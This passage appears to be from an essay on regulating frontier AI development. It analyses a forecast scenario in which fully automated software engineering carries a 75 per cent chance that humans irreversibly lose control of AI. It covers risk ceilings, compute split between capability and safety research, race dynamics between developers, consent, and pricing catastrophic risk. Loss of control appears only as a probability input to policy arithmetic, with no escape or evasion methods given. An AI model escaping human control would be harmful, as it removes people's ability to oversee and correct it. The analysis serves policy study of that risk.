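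His scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. A company divides its computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The risk ceiling is about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies, and no stage may come more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

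The regulator's ability to keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Without any safety research, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. If all computing power went to safety research, and the research were as productive as Gan's scenario implies, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task 17.2 months. The regulator has 18 + 12 = 30 months. If research were less than 57 per cent (17.2/30) as productive as the scenario implies, the regulator could not keep both promises under any policy.

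Gan then describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the implied value. For the first year, the company spends all its computing power on safety research and does not advance its AI. Computing power doubles every six months, so by the end of the year the company has four times as much. It can then follow the full-speed development schedule exactly one year late, using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on safety.

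| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out (implied value = 1) | Can she promise both limits? | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | |
| From 0.57 up to 0.69 | Unknown | |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% |

The safety-first policy leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe if productivity is 0.69, and 2 per cent if it is 1, the value assumed in the 75 per cent risk at full speed. The policy gives up 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, but customers get nothing for the first 30 months. If the regulator can rule out productivity below 1, another plan gives up only 4.1 per cent of the value and leaves an 8 per cent risk.

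Gan stresses that the inputs to these figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project's forecasters. Other forecasters put the risk far below 75 per cent. The result also depends on early safety research continuing to work on later systems. If half of that research stopped being useful as AI became more capable, the safety-first policy would require research to be more productive than the scenario implies.

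Even if the inputs are right, the ceiling provides less protection than it seems to. A company that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months, along with its two competitors, would create a total risk of about 77 per cent. The safety-first policy does much better only because it stays well below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on the total risk over the whole period would address the danger more directly.

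An expected utility maximiser might reach a similar conclusion without any ceiling. If losing control is as bad as extinction, then with Jones's usual discounting and a gamma of 2 she should accept a risk of at most 30 per cent, even for infinite consumption and halved mortality. She should therefore refuse a 75 per cent risk. For infinite consumption alone her cutoff is 7.1 per cent, so she would also refuse the 8 per cent risk that remains under the safety-first policy.

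### Errors, consent and competitors

One argument for a firm limit is that developers will misjudge the risk. Suppose ten companies could each launch the same system, whose true risk is 10 per cent, and each will launch if its own estimate is below 7.1 per cent. Each estimate is equally likely to be 5, 10 or 15 per cent. The estimates are right on average, but there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one company estimates 5 per cent and launches. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. The curse is a good argument for having a single outside assessor decide for everyone, whatever rule the assessor follows.

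A developer also imposes the risk on people who have not agreed to it. A mountaineer may accept a 1 per cent chance of death for herself, but she has no right to impose the same chance on a village. A 1 per cent risk of extinction would expose 8 billion people, none of whom could opt out. Yet requiring everyone's consent would rule out almost any public project, since even a new road will probably kill someone. Delay can also harm people without their consent, because some may die of diseases that a safe AI would have cured. Consent is therefore a better guide to who should set the limit than to what the limit should be. A vote or a legislature can set one level of risk for people who disagree about it, but a company has no authority to do so.

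Competition gives developers a reason to accept risks they would all rather avoid. Suppose two companies can each launch now, with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, or wait until the risk is 2 per cent. To either company, winning the race is worth 100, losing it 50 and a catastrophe 0. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning.

| | The other waits | The other launches now |
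|---|---|---|
| Value of waiting | 73.5 | 45 |
| Value of launching now | 90 | 67.5 |

Each company does better by launching now, whatever the other does, so both launch and get 67.5. If a limit made them both wait, each would get 73.5 and the world would be safer. A limit that bound only one of them would leave the risk at 10 per cent and let the other launch first. This is why Gan pairs the ceiling with a maximum delay, though his model includes the rival only as a deadline and leaves out how it might respond.

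Slowing development can also raise the risk of catastrophe. Gan calculates that if safety research achieved nothing, rules that cut the computing power for capability research to 7.7 per cent would raise that risk by 5.4 percentage points. Development would pass through the same dangerous steps, but each dangerous system would be in use for longer.

### The price hidden in a limit

Any fixed limit above zero allows some risk and so implies a trade between lives and money, although defenders of such limits sometimes present them as a way to avoid that trade. A limit of zero would avoid it but would forbid nearly everything. With Jones's utility function for a gamma of 2, and consumption that would otherwise stay the same, a 1 per cent risk of extinction is worth accepting only for a permanent rise in consumption of at least 6.5 per cent, and a 5 per cent risk only for a rise of at least 46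 per cent. A limit of 1 per cent is therefore too lax for an AI that would make people 3 per cent richer and may be too strict for one that would cure most diseases.

A fixed limit also makes expected welfare jump at the threshold. Suppose the regulator allows a risk of up to 1 per cent, and an AI would bring infinite consumption. At a risk of 0.99 per cent she permits it, and expected welfare is 346.5. At 1.01 per cent she forbids it, and welfare is 325. A difference of 0.02 percentage points in the estimated risk therefore changes welfare by more than 6 per cent. Someone who treated the limit as a basic preference would violate continuity, like the person who would refuse any chance of death, however small, for a second candy bar.

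The jump also gives developers bad incentives. A company just below the limit gains nothing from making its system safer. A company whose system has an estimated risk of 0.9 per cent also has a reason to avoid a test with a one-in-ten chance of showing that the risk is 9 per cent. And the regulator has to decide which risks to add together, as does anyone who ignores small probabilities. Three companies that each run a 1 per cent risk every month create a total risk of about 30 per cent in a year.

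These objections count more against treating a limit as a moral boundary than against using one as a practical rule. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is easier to enforce than an instruction to weigh the benefits of arriving sooner against the danger to pedestrians, even though nobody thinks driving becomes wrong at exactly 51. A regulator who expects biased estimates and commercial pressure may get better results from a simple limit than from asking each company to maximise expected utility. She still has to choose the limit by comparing its likely benefits and drawbacks.

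She could avoid the jump by charging developers for the risk they create. If a life is worth 10 million dollars, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people would cost a company 80 billion dollars, and halving the risk would save it 40 billion. A 1 per cent risk would cost 800 trillion dollars, several times the world's yearly output. No company could pay that, so the charge would amount to a ban on risks as large as the ones researchers report for AI.
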